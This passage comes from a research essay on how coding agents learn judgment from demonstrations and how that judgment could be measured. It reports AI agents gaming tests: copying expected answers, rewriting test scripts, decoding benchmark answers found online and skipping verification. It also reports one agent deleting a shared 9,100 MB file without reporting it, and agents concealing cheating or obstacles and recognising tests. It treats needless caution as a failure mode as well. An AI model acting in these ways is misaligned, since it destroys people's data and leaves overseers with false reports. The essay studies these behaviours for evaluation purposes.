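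Routine checks are more likely to survive the filter, and they seem to matter a lot. In *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on 8,100 successful runs by DeepSeek-V3.2. They then repeated the training, but did not train the student to produce any turn in which the teacher only looked at something, such as a file or a folder listing, though the student could still read those turns and their output. Its success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks with automatic tests, fell from 20.6% to 13.8%.

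Part of that loss could come from having fewer turns to learn from, so the researchers also compared versions that left out equal numbers of turns. The success rate fell to about 17% when they removed half of the checks on files or folders that the teacher then worked on, but only to 19.7% when they removed as many unrelated checks.

### Small slips in a long task

A good demonstration shows what an expert does in situations that experts get into. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, analyzed what happens when the learner gets into others. Suppose a task has T steps, each bad step costs at most 1, and the learner departs from the expert's choice in a share ε of the expert's situations. The learner's expected total cost can then exceed the expert's by as much as

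εT².

One factor of T comes from the number of chances to make a mistake. The other arises because a mistake can lead to a situation the expert never recorded, where the learner may do badly for the rest of the task.

With a 1% chance of a slip per step, an agent has about a 60% chance of completing 50 steps without one. If everything after the first slip goes wrong, it spends an average of about 11 of the 50 steps off course. For a task of 100 steps, the chance of finishing without a slip falls to 37%, and the agent spends an average of 37 steps off course. Doubling the length of the task therefore more than triples the average number of steps off course. If the agent could correct every slip immediately, the average number of bad steps would be 0.5 in the shorter task and 1 in the longer one.

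One possible reason expert data fails under pressure is that it lacks examples of the trouble agents get into. An experienced engineer would probably query the table after the first or second exception, so her recordings would not show a fifth failed attempt or a half-deleted table. An agent that has retried five times therefore has no demonstration to follow, and it may fall back on what it learned in pretraining, including forum advice to force the operation.

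The quadratic growth is a worst case. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proved that the learner's shortfall relative to the expert can grow only in proportion to T when the learner minimizes the −log p penalty. The proof also requires that the expert always makes the same choice in the same situation and that the learner can copy the expert exactly. Language models are trained to minimize this penalty, but the other two conditions are doubtful for coding agents, because experts vary their choices and a small model may be unable to reproduce the behavior of a large one.

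Measurements on coding agents show a growing gap between student and expert. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) compared two student models with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose runs they had already been trained on. The students and Claude each attempted ten programming tasks 50 times. At each turn, the researchers converted the run's history into a list of numbers representing its content, and measured how far the students' histories were from Claude's. The distance shrank slightly until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then continued to rise.

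An agent that drifts from the expert's behavior doesn't always fail. In *Beyond Final Code*, Chen, Ma and Jiang (2026) examined 3,977 attempts by eight agents, most of them from late 2024, to resolve real GitHub issues. The agents succeeded in 54.4% of attempts without a Python error and 58.6% of those with one or two errors. The rate fell to 37.2% with 11 to 15 errors and 22.6% with more than 20. The agents evidently coped with a few errors, but harder tasks produce more errors, so the decline doesn't show that the errors caused the failures.

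### Corrections in the learner's own situations

The classic remedy is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. The learner first trains on the expert's runs and then attempts the tasks itself. The expert then records what they would have done in each situation the learner reached. The learner trains again on all the data collected so far, and the cycle repeats. In the migration example, an engineer would look at the agent's session after its fifth failed attempt and write the query the agent should run next.

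After enough rounds, the learner's extra cost is at most about

u · T · ε,

where ε is now the error rate in situations that the learner itself reaches. The factor *u* is the most that one wrong step can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterward. If an expert can undo any mistake in a few steps, *u* is small and the cost grows only in proportion to T. But Ross and colleagues note that *u* can be as large as T in the worst case, and the guarantee is then no better than the one for plain imitation.

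Deleting customer records that have no backup is close to this worst case, because even an expert can't recover them. The most useful corrections would therefore come just before a destructive command, when the agent has failed several times and the data still exists.

Two groups have adapted the idea to coding agents, using stronger models as experts. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) randomly chose whether a student or a teacher took each turn in a run, and reduced the teacher's share as training continued. The teacher also labeled every turn with the step it would take. The researchers tested the students on 466 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real GitHub issues with automatic tests. A 4-billion-parameter student resolved 27.3% of them after this training, versus 22.9% after plain fine-tuning on the teacher's successful runs. For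 an 8-billion-parameter student, the figures were 29.8% and 23.4%.

Lauffer and colleagues let the student start each session alone, then handed it to the expert at a random turn. The expert received the history as if it had taken the earlier steps itself. Their larger student resolved 31.2% of SWE-bench Verified issues before fine-tuning and 36.0% after fine-tuning on 3,000 complete expert runs. Fine-tuning instead on a smaller mixture of 961 runs with a handover and 961 complete expert runs raised the rate to 39.0%. Increasing the complete runs in the mixture to 2,000 raised it to 40.0%.

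In another version, the researchers also trained the larger student to predict the steps it had taken before the handover. Although all these runs had ended in success, the student's success rate fell from 40.0% to 31.8%, which removed nearly all the benefit of training on the expert's steps. This is some of the best evidence that the source of a step matters even when the final code passes its tests. But the same change made no difference to a smaller student, and both students were models, which may get stuck in ways that human beginners don't.

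Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *ReTerm*, trained a model to recover from failed attempts. Each time a 9-billion-parameter model failed a terminal task, they saved the state of the machine and had a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, continue from there. They told it that the previous attempt had failed, but not which hidden tests it had failed. They also instructed it to inspect what the attempt had left behind, reread the task, diagnose the failure and decide what to keep, repair or discard. They removed these detailed instructions before training, so that the weaker model would learn to recover without them. Fine-tuning on about 6,000 such recoveries raised the weaker model's success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 20.2% to 25.8%.

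Recordings with more mistakes do not necessarily train better students. Yang and colleagues compared the shortest and longest successful runs by DeepSeek-V3.2 on the same hard tasks. The longest runs averaged 3.8 turns with errors, compared with 2.7 for the shortest, but produced slightly weaker students. These errors were the teacher's own, whereas the recoveries in *ReTerm* began from the student's mistakes. The reasoning behind DAgger would predict that only recoveries from the student's mistakes help much, but a difference of about one error per run is a weak test of that prediction.

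Failed tasks can also provide useful training data when the agent starts over instead of recovering from the failed state. *FailForge* (2026) describes an agent that diagnoses a failed run, writes a short piece of advice based on the diagnosis, and tries again with that advice in its prompt. The agent then solved more than 26% of the tasks it had failed. The researchers deleted the advice from the recordings of these successful runs and added the recordings to the training data. A small model trained on this data scored 6.6 points higher on SWE-bench Verified than one trained only on first-time successes, with the largest gains on the hardest problems.

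### The strongest agent was the weakest teacher

If skilled authors produce the best training data, the strongest agent should make the best teacher. Yang and colleagues tested this with four models and found the opposite. They used 8,100 tasks that all four teachers had solved, so every student trained on successful solutions to the same problems. The table also shows how often a teacher looked at the relevant file or folder before acting on it. Yang and colleagues call this the targeted observation ratio:

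(actions that follow a check of the same file or folder) / (all actions).

| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Actions preceded by a relevant check | Score of 8B student | Score of 32B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4% | 2.5% | 5.6% | 15.5% |
| GLM-5 | 56.2% | 7.3% | 8.6% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 52.5% | 6.5% | 8.6% | 17.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.3% | 13.4% | 10.5% | 20.6% |

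All the scores are from Terminal-Bench 2.0. Claude solved the training tasks in an average of 3.8 turns, and DeepSeek needed 7.3. A strong agent can often guess correctly what a file contains and skip the check, but a weaker student that copies the shortcut will guess wrong more often. Human experts may also skip checks. An engineer who has worked on a database for years might know without checking that it is the live one, and a recording of her session would then teach an agent to act without checking.

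A follow-up experiment nearly separates the effect of expertise from that of care. Yang and colleagues instructed Claude to inspect the environment thoroughly before changing anything, then recorded it on the same tasks again. The share of Claude's actions preceded by a relevant check rose from 2.5% to 6.6%, and the 32-billion-parameter student's score rose from about 15% to 19.5%. The teacher's knowledge was the same both times, so the improvement came from how the teacher worked. Claude itself also solved 95.4% of a larger set of tasks with the instruction, up from 88.7%.

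Formatting differences can still make comparisons between teachers misleading. *Hybrid-Gym* (2026) reports that training on successful runs by o3-mini made a student worse, while successful runs by two other models on the same tasks helped. This was mainly because o3-mini often put its reasoning and its commands in separate turns, so the student learned to produce reasoning without ever calling a tool. After the researchers joined the turns, the same runs became useful. An experiment comparing recordings by novices and experts would have to rule out such formatting differences.

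Yang and colleagues built their tasks from Stack Overflow questions with accepted answers. A language model turned each question into an exercise with files, a reference solution and tests, and the teachers then solved it from scratch. The training data could therefore show a capable agent solving a beginner's problem. *Terminal-Universe* (2026) likewise reconstructs working environments from old recordings, and reports that solving the recovered tasks again produced better training data than the original recordings. Developers may therefore be able to use beginners' material without teaching models beginners' solutions.

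### How far a small, careful set can go

Expert work is expensive to collect, so it matters how much a model needs. Xiao and colleagues trace the idea of training on very small datasets to *LIMA* (2023), which used 1,000 curated examples to turn a pretrained model into an effective assistant. Fine-tuning the open model GLM-4.5 on their 78 recordings raised its score on AgencyBench, a set of ten multi-part tasks, from 45.1% to 73.5%. Fine-tuning the same model on 10,000 samples from a public dataset for coding agents raised it only to 47.8%.

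The result is better evidence for careful selection than for small datasets. A public set of 260 samples lowered the score to 29.2%, and one of 7,610 samples lowered it to 36.7%. The datasets also differed in tasks, tools and length, so people's skill is only one possible reason for the gap. The students weren't necessarily better engineers than whoever produced the other data, and GPT-5 took most of the recorded steps.

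The gain may also be partly specific to the benchmark. *LIMI* illustrates its queries with a browser version of the board game Gomoku, built up from basic rules to an advanced computer opponent. One of the ten AgencyBench tasks has almost the same description. Across seven other test scores reported in the paper, the fine-tuned model averages 45.6% and the original averages 42.1%. That is a real improvement from 78 examples, but much smaller than the headline figure.

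The hand-checked set of security repairs outperformed an unchecked set about 19 times as large, which also supports favoring quality over quantity. But the result doesn't show whether experts wrote the repairs, and a careful reviewer could assemble such a set from the work of people at every skill level.

### Task success is not judgment

Nearly all of this evidence concerns whether agents finish tasks. The five most detailed studies measure little that resembles judgment.

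| Study | Main result | Closest measure of judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | Task success | None |
| Yang and colleagues | Task success | Checks before actions, counted in the demonstrations |
| Li and colleagues | Task success | Types of failure, sorted by a language model |
| Lauffer and colleagues | Task success | Types of failure, including ignored instructions |
| Xie and colleagues | Task success | Recovery after five types of error |

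Yang and colleagues counted checks in the teachers' runs but did not report how often the students checked afterward. The students' higher scores suggest that they learned to check, but a direct count would be better evidence.

In the tests by Lauffer and colleagues, a language model attributed 40.8% of the larger student's wrong patches to a failure to follow instructions before training on 3,000 expert runs, and 22.8% afterward. The drop is encouraging because an order to leave the live database alone is also an instruction, but the tasks were ordinary bug fixes.

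Li and colleagues report less reassuring results. Before fine-tuning, their 4-billion-parameter model submitted a patch for 52.1% of the issues and resolved 11.2%. After plain fine-tuning on successful runs, it submitted one for 97.6% and resolved 22.9%, so the share of issues with a wrong patch rose from about 41% to 75%. When the original model submitted nothing, it had usually run out of turns or context rather than held back out of caution. But the demonstrations taught it to submit a patch far more reliably than they taught it to submit a correct one, and successful runs contain no examples of an agent admitting defeat.

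Checking is also only part of judgment. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) examined ten terminal agents and found that they tried to verify a finished solution more than 99% of the time. When a check correctly revealed an error, they repaired it only 49% of the time on average. Even after all its training, Xie and colleagues' agent recovered from at most 32% of errors in every category except misused commands. An agent that knows its work is wrong and can't fix it should tell the user, but neither measure shows how often agents do that.

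### Experts as graders

Experts can also judge an agent's work instead of demonstrating their own. Often, a grader chooses the better of two attempts at a task, and training makes the model more likely to produce what graders prefer. The value of these choices, which developers call preference data, depends on what the graders notice.

Consider the script that deletes duplicate accounts with no orders. One version stops when a query times out, and the other substitutes zero and finishes. Let *d* be the share of graders who realize that the zero could delete a real customer's account, and suppose that they always choose the version that stops. The remaining graders choose the version that finishes with probability *w*. The safer version then wins a share of the comparisons equal to

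d + (1 − d)(1 − w).

If *w* is 80% and a quarter of the graders notice the danger, the safer script wins only 40% of the time, so training will favor the silent fallback. Training would favor the safer script only if more than 37.5% of the graders noticed the danger. These numbers are invented, but they show that hiring more graders of the same kind wouldn't help, because they would share the same error. The Stack Overflow votes that favored insecure answers are a crude form of the same process.

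An expert who grades only the final patch can't tell whether the agent checked the database or was lucky. Automatic tests also check only the result. Lauffer and colleagues found that some runs passed every test even though the agent had repeated the same action three times in a row or called file-reading commands at least 20 times in a row. Their larger student model's success rate was 36.4% with these runs in the training data and 40.0% without them.

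A simple rule is enough to find such loops. Broken instructions are harder to detect, so Xie and colleagues used a language model to review suspicious runs. The model had to read the teacher's commands and quote the exact constraint the teacher had broken, and it could not excuse a run just because the tests had passed. This works when the task states the constraint. If nobody wrote down that the customer table must be preserved, spotting the problem requires knowledge of databases and the business, and an expert would be most valuable in such cases.

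### What survives reinforcement learning

Many developers apply reinforcement learning after the demonstrations, which could preserve, strengthen or erase what the agent learned from them. Skills that help complete tasks seem to survive. The agent trained by Xie and colleagues scored 25.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 after the recovery demonstrations. Reinforcement learning that included practice from its own failed states raised this to 34.8%. Standard reinforcement learning without that practice reached 28.0%.

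In experiments by Li and colleagues, reinforcement learning was a poor substitute for demonstrations. Without any demonstrations first, it raised their smaller model's success rate only from 11.2% to 11.6%. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because they used just 293 tasks for reinforcement learning and 2,338 for the other methods. But the result is what one would expect if reward can strengthen only what a model already does occasionally.

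Careful habits are more vulnerable because the reward may not detect them. Xie and colleagues excluded demonstrations that broke an explicit constraint, but their reward during reinforcement learning came only from the task's tests. The method makes 16 attempts at each task and gives each attempt a value of

(its score − the group's average score) / the group's standard deviation.

Two attempts that pass the same tests therefore get the same value, even if one ignored a constraint. The researchers did not report whether their agent broke constraints more often after this stage.

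The earlier formula for fallbacks, in which a score advantage of Δ multiplies the odds of a behavior by exp(Δ/β), gives an idea of what could happen. Suppose that after fine-tuning, an agent checks in 90% of cases which database it is using, and that β is again 0.01. That rate will rise to 98.5% if the check raises the chance of passing by two percentage points, stay at 90% if it makes no difference, and fall to 55% if it lowers the chance by two points.

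A check can lower the score by using up a turn, since Xie and colleagues limited each attempt to 32 turns. Looking at a file before editing it is probably worth the turn, because Claude solved more tasks when it was instructed to inspect files first. But training tasks typically run in disposable containers that hold no real customers' data, so checking whether a database is live always shows that it isn't. An agent could learn from thousands of such tasks that this check wastes a turn, even if every expert in its demonstrations made it.

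## How to measure judgment, and the experiment that is missing

A coding agent can pass every test after a reckless decision and fail after a sensible one. If it forces the failed migration without checking the data, and the database happens to be a throwaway copy, the tests pass. If it instead finds that two accounts with the same address have different orders and asks the shop's owner what to do, the tests fail because the rule against duplicate addresses is still missing when the session ends.

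A better measure scores the decision on what the agent knew when it made it. Let *p* be the probability, on that evidence, that a command will destroy something valuable. Let *L* be the cost of the loss, and *c* the cost of checking or asking first. The agent should hold back when

p × L > c.

Suppose there is a 2% chance that the database is live, losing it would destroy 1,000 hours of work, and asking a question takes half an hour. The expected loss from going ahead without asking is 20 hours, so the agent should ask. If the agent has already read that the database is a copy full of invented customers, the chance that it is live may be only 0.01%. The expected loss is then six minutes, so asking would waste time. People who write a test scenario control all three quantities, so they can make the right choice clear. In a real session, they would have to estimate them.

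### What to count

Good judgment in the migration case involves several kinds of behavior, and each count can mislead in its own way.

| What to count | Example | How the count can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Reversibility checks | The agent confirms which database is live and whether a backup exists | It may ignore what it finds |
| Questions | It asks which of the two accounts to keep | It may ask things it could have looked up |
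| Stopping | It leaves the data alone when nobody answers | It may only have run out of turns |
| Honest reporting | It tells the owner that the rule is not in place | It may leave out the command it regrets |
| Needless caution | It refuses to reset a database it knows to be disposable | The scenario may be less safe than its writer thought |

To measure honest reporting, researchers have to check the agent's report against the record of its commands, because they can't rely on its answers alone. AISI, a British government institute, reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that models did not consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat when asked, and described those attempts as wrong less than half the time. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on one kind of reporting failure, "blocker deception", which concerns whether a model discloses the obstacles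 that stopped its work.

Needless caution has to be part of the score because an agent that never does anything also never deletes anything. One solution is to write each scenario in two versions, one where the command is dangerous and one where the files show that it is safe. The score is then

(share of dangerous versions in which the agent holds back) − (share of safe versions in which it holds back).

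An agent gets zero if it always asks or never asks. It gets 70 points if it holds back in 90% of the dangerous versions and 20% of the safe ones.

### Planted temptations

The most common way to test for bad shortcuts is to give the agent a chance to take one and count how often it does. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems in a folder that also held test cases and the script that runs them. An agent could copy the expected answers into its program or rewrite the script so that everything passed. *EvilGenie* also held back 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten, without telling the agent. A program that only memorized the visible answers should fail these hidden tests.

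Cheating on a contest problem is quite different from forcing a migration. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks closer to a forced migration, because one of the available shortcuts is to skip a verification step. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) planted shortcuts in command-line tasks so that a program can detect their use. It also varied how much the prompt revealed about the shortcut, to see whether a warning prevents tricks that it doesn't describe.

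The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, reports how often 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the highest as 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, which is closely related to destructive commands, an agent had to free up space in a cache that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

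Models from the same company also differ widely. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1%, compared with 14.1% for Claude Opus 5. The share of beginners in either company's training data probably did not change enough to explain this. Later training is a more likely explanation, although the companies may have changed many things at once. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, cheating did not rise or fall with a model's ability, and AISI similarly concluded that the details of training, including training meant to make models behave well, have a substantial effect.

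The tracker has two limits as a measure of judgment. It counts only cheating, so an agent that refused every task would get a perfect score. The published rates also don't include a comparison of the same task with and without pressure.

Tests that plant a temptation also need a clear rule. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated a test in which OpenAI's Astra has access to a chess program and a prompt tells it that it is being evaluated on its "ability to play chess". Astra used the program in all 20 attempts and never disclosed it. Hoang then added a file defining "your own ability" as what the model can work out by itself, and Astra used the program in none of five attempts. Five attempts are too few to rule out a rate of 40%, but the fall from 100% is clear. At least part of the apparent cheating came from an instruction that could reasonably be read in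 two ways, though this ambiguity does less to excuse Astra's failure to disclose the program.

### Experts and model graders

Many decisions break no explicit rule, so somebody has to judge whether they were reasonable. A panel of experienced engineers is the obvious choice for the migration case. They should see the session only up to the moment of decision and write down what they would do next before they see what the agent did. They should never learn the outcome, because people who know that a database was lost will tend to find the command reckless.

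Experts will disagree, and researchers usually measure this with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

There are no good figures for how well panels agree when they rate agents' judgment. The closest come from studies in which people sorted rejected pull requests by the reason for rejection. In *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh, 2026), two raters disagreed on 93 of 306 cases, with a kappa of 0.605. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026), two raters started at a kappa of 0.55 and reached 0.91 after discussing their disagreements and refining the categories. Panels probably need the same kind of practice, and they may find it harder to agree on whether a command was reckless than on why somebody closed a pull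 request. Even a panel with high agreement can be wrong, since its members may share a misconception about the tool.

Model graders are far cheaper than human reviewers. Gabor and colleagues compared a model judge, the hidden tests and a check for edited test files with human review. The judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and the hidden tests added little. This is encouraging for detecting cheating, but the cases that need an expert are mostly the ambiguous ones. AISI tuned its grader to raise fewer false alarms, checked it against cheating that people had identified, and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds. At NIST, the US standards institute, people confirmed every reported case of cheating in agent evaluations, but this could not reveal cases that the transcript-review tool had missed.

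Even a good grader can distort the rate of a rare behavior. If the true rate is *r*, and the grader flags a share *h* of the real cases and a share *f* of the innocent ones, the measured rate is

r·h + (1 − r)·f.

With a true rate of 4%, *h* = 80% and *f* = 3%, the measured rate is 6.1%, and almost half of the flagged runs have no fault. Measured differences between models also shrink, because the formula multiplies them by *h* − *f*. A true difference of ten points would be measured as 7.7 points, assuming the grader has the same error rates for both models. A grader influenced by tidy code and confident explanations would miss more of the faults in the work of a model that had learned to write like an expert.

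### What maintainers accept and later undo

Real projects provide evidence that doesn't depend on designed tests. When an agent opens a pull request, the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it, and they can later revert (undo) it. Several groups have studied the same collection of pull requests that five agents opened in GitHub projects with more than 100 stars.

Rejection is a poor sign of bad work. Ehsani and colleagues examined 600 rejected pull requests and found that 228 had received no meaningful human attention, 142 duplicated other work, and only 19 were rejected mainly for an incorrect implementation. In *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*, Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026) found no explanation for 67.9% of the rejected agent pull requests they sampled and 62.4% of the rejected human ones. Devin, one of the five agents, can close its own inactive pull requests, which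 accounts for about a third of its rejections in that sample. Abujadallah and colleagues looked only at bug fixes and left out OpenAI's Codex. Maintainers or automatic rules had rejected 46.41% of these fixes, and about half of the sampled rejections had no clear reason.

Merge rates also depend on the kind of task. Ehsani and colleagues found that projects merged 84% of agents' documentation changes but only 55% of their performance improvements, so an agent that people use mostly for documentation will look better by this measure.

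Reverts are better evidence of whether the work held up. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) covers 37,623 pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025, including 4,027 by people, and follows the merged ones for 90 days. The table combines those results with acceptance rates from Nakashima and colleagues, who used a slightly different selection.

| Author | Accepted | Reverted within 90 days | Median lines changed |
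|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 85.8% | 6.1% | 63 |
| People | 82.6% | 11.5% | 52 |
| Cursor | 74.6% | 11.4% | 96 |
| Claude Code | 71.3% | 10.5% | 495 |
| Devin | 55.5% | 14.5% | 61 |
| GitHub Copilot | 55.0% | 12.5% | 76 |

Projects reverted Codex's pull requests about half as often as people's, and Devin's somewhat more often than people's. Revert rates for the other three agents did not differ significantly from people's. Kraishan also searched the added code for security smells, which are patterns that often indicate a vulnerability. At least one appeared in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of people's. Claude Code was the exception at 9.5%, but its pull requests were also several times larger. Passwords and keys written directly into the code may be the most telling smell, because they are a classic beginner's mistake. They appeared in 0.9% of the agents' pull requests and 2.2%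 of people's.

On these measures, the agents' work mostly looks no worse than that of people who contribute to fairly popular projects, who presumably include many experienced developers. This counts against the simple claim that agents code like novices. The agents also differ from one another more than they differ as a group from people. That is hard to explain by novice code in public sources, because everyone who builds agents can use those sources.

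The comparison has weaknesses, though. Nobody assigned the tasks at random, and people may give agents small, well-defined jobs. Only 9,750 of the agents' pull requests came from projects that also supplied the human ones. The revert comparison includes 17,756 pull requests from Codex alone, so at least 45% of Codex's came from projects with no human pull requests to compare them with. Kraishan identified reverts by the wording of later commits to each pull request's most-changed file, which misses rewrites that aren't described as reverts and may count reverts of other changes. The security result also conflicts with Baumann and colleagues' session logs, in which agents' commits introduced more security problems per line than people's.

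More importantly, the eight kinds of smell don't include swallowed exceptions, and a merged patch doesn't show which commands the agent ran while producing it. A silent fallback may cause no trouble for 90 days, and nobody can revert the deletion of a database. An agent could therefore write better code than most contributors and still show poor judgment when a migration fails for the fifth time.

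### Models that recognize a test

Scenarios can measure commands and pressure directly, but only if the agent behaves in them as it would at work. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated. A model that recognizes an evaluation doesn't always behave better. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, then found and decoded the answers online.

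For experiments on pressure, the likeliest problem is that the agent doesn't believe in the deadline. Suppose an agent recognizes a share *a* of the scenarios as tests, and in those it behaves as if there were no pressure. Then

measured effect of pressure = (1 − a) × real effect.

If the agent recognizes half of the scenarios, the experiment will find only half of the effect.

Researchers can reduce the problem by building scenarios from real repositories and leaving out sentences such as the one in Hoang's chess prompt. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they don't enter training data. This prevents models from recognizing particular items, but not the general style of a test. Finding out afterward which scenarios a model recognized is harder. AISI found that models often didn't mention their cheating in their reasoning, and they might also not mention suspecting that they are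 being tested.

### Two copies of one model

These methods can show how an agent behaves, but not whether it learned that behavior from novices. No published experiment seems to vary the skill of the people who wrote the training data and then measure an agent's judgment with and without pressure. The existing experiments each vary something else.

*ParaStudent* trained on novices' homework but had no matching model trained on experts' work. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* also comes close to the missing experiment. It uses a set of 8,993 tasks to test whether training on minor cheating leads to cheating when the stakes are high, but its training data vary in behavior rather than in the skill of whoever produced them. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments that randomized what agents saw before a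 task. On a new problem, 70% of agents cheated if they had earlier seen a teammate cheat successfully, compared with 32% if they had seen an empty record. A 38-point effect from context alone could easily hide a smaller one from training, so any test of the author-expertise hypothesis has to give its models identical prompts and histories.

The missing experiment would start from one base model, preferably one whose pretraining data ends before agents wrote much public code. Researchers would recruit novices and experts, give them the same programming tasks and record their sessions. They should choose the experts by a practical test, because years of experience predict little. They would then fine-tune one copy of the model on the novices' solutions and another on the experts'. Both sets would need the same tasks, topics, number of tokens and format, since a difference in layout alone can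 ruin a demonstration.

Whether to match the sets for correctness is harder to decide. Novices will fail more tasks, and a copy trained on failed work may behave badly for that reason alone. Keeping only the solutions that pass the tests would remove this difference, but also some of the bad habits under study. Running both versions is probably best. Another copy, trained on work that experts did under time pressure, would help to separate lack of skill from lack of care.

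Both copies would then face scenarios like the failed migration, in a calm version and a version with pressure. The calm version must have as many turns and failed attempts as the other, which *PropensityBench* did not ensure. Each scenario would also need a safe twin. The researchers would count the share of runs in which each copy takes an action that is too risky given what it knows. The quantity of interest is

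(novice under pressure − novice at rest) − (expert under pressure − expert at rest),

where "novice" and "expert" stand for the copies trained on each group's work. It shows how much more pressure affects the copy trained on novices. If it is zero but the novice copy takes more risks in both conditions, the weaker form of the hypothesis survives and the stronger form fails.

### How many runs it would take

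Suppose the experiment gives these invented rates of risky action:

| | At rest | Under pressure | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on novices | 6% | 18% | 12 points |
| Trained on experts | 4% | 7% | 3 points |

The quantity of interest is 12 − 3 = 9 points. To find its margin of error, add up the uncertainty of all four rates. With *n* independent runs in each cell of the table, the 95% margin is

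1.96 × √( Σ p(1 − p) / n ).

The four values of p(1 − p) add up to 0.3075. With 500 runs per cell, or 2,000 in all, the margin is 4.9 points, so the true value is probably between about 4 and 14 points. The same runs could not establish a 2-point difference between the copies at rest, because the margin would be 2.7 points.

The answer also depends on whether risk is measured in percentage points or odds. Pressure multiplies the novice copy's odds of a risky action by 3.4 and the expert copy's by 1.8, a ratio of 1.9. The 95% interval for that ratio is about 0.9 to 3.9, which includes 1, meaning no difference. The same data would therefore support the stronger hypothesis in percentage points but would not settle it in odds, so researchers would have to choose a scale before seeing the results. Percentage points seem more useful here because they show how many extra databases are at risk.

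Repeated scenarios make the margin wider. Writing 500 good scenarios is a lot of work, so researchers might write 25 and run each one 20 times per cell. But runs of the same scenario tend to end alike. If an obvious warning stops a copy the first time, it will probably do so the other 19 times, and those runs add little information. With *m* runs per scenario and a correlation of ρ between them, the margin grows by a factor of

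√(1 + (m − 1)ρ).

For *m* = 20 and ρ = 0.2, the factor is about 2.2 and the margin rises to almost 11 points, so the nine-point result could be chance. With 250 scenarios and two runs of each, the margin would be only 5.3 points. Using the same scenarios in all four cells helps because it cancels out each scenario's general difficulty, though not differences in how a scenario affects each copy under pressure. Gray Swan's published interval for Claude Opus 5.5, from 1.2% to 7.8%, is about as wide as 140 independent runs would give. With that much information in each cell, the margin would be about nine points.

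Test recognition would make the difference even harder to detect. If both copies recognized half of the scenarios as tests, the nine-point difference would shrink to 4.5 points, which is less than the margin of error even with 500 independent runs per cell.

The experiment also needs several trained copies per group, because fine-tuning involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, and two copies trained on the same data will not respond to pressure identically. If that response typically varies by 3 points from copy to copy, an experiment with one copy per group has a total margin of error of about 9.6 points, however carefully the researchers chose their scenarios. Using five copies per group, with the same 500 runs per cell divided among them, would reduce it to about 6. The researchers could then give every copy the same reinforcement learning and repeat the test, because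 a difference that disappears after this training would matter little to people who use finished agents.
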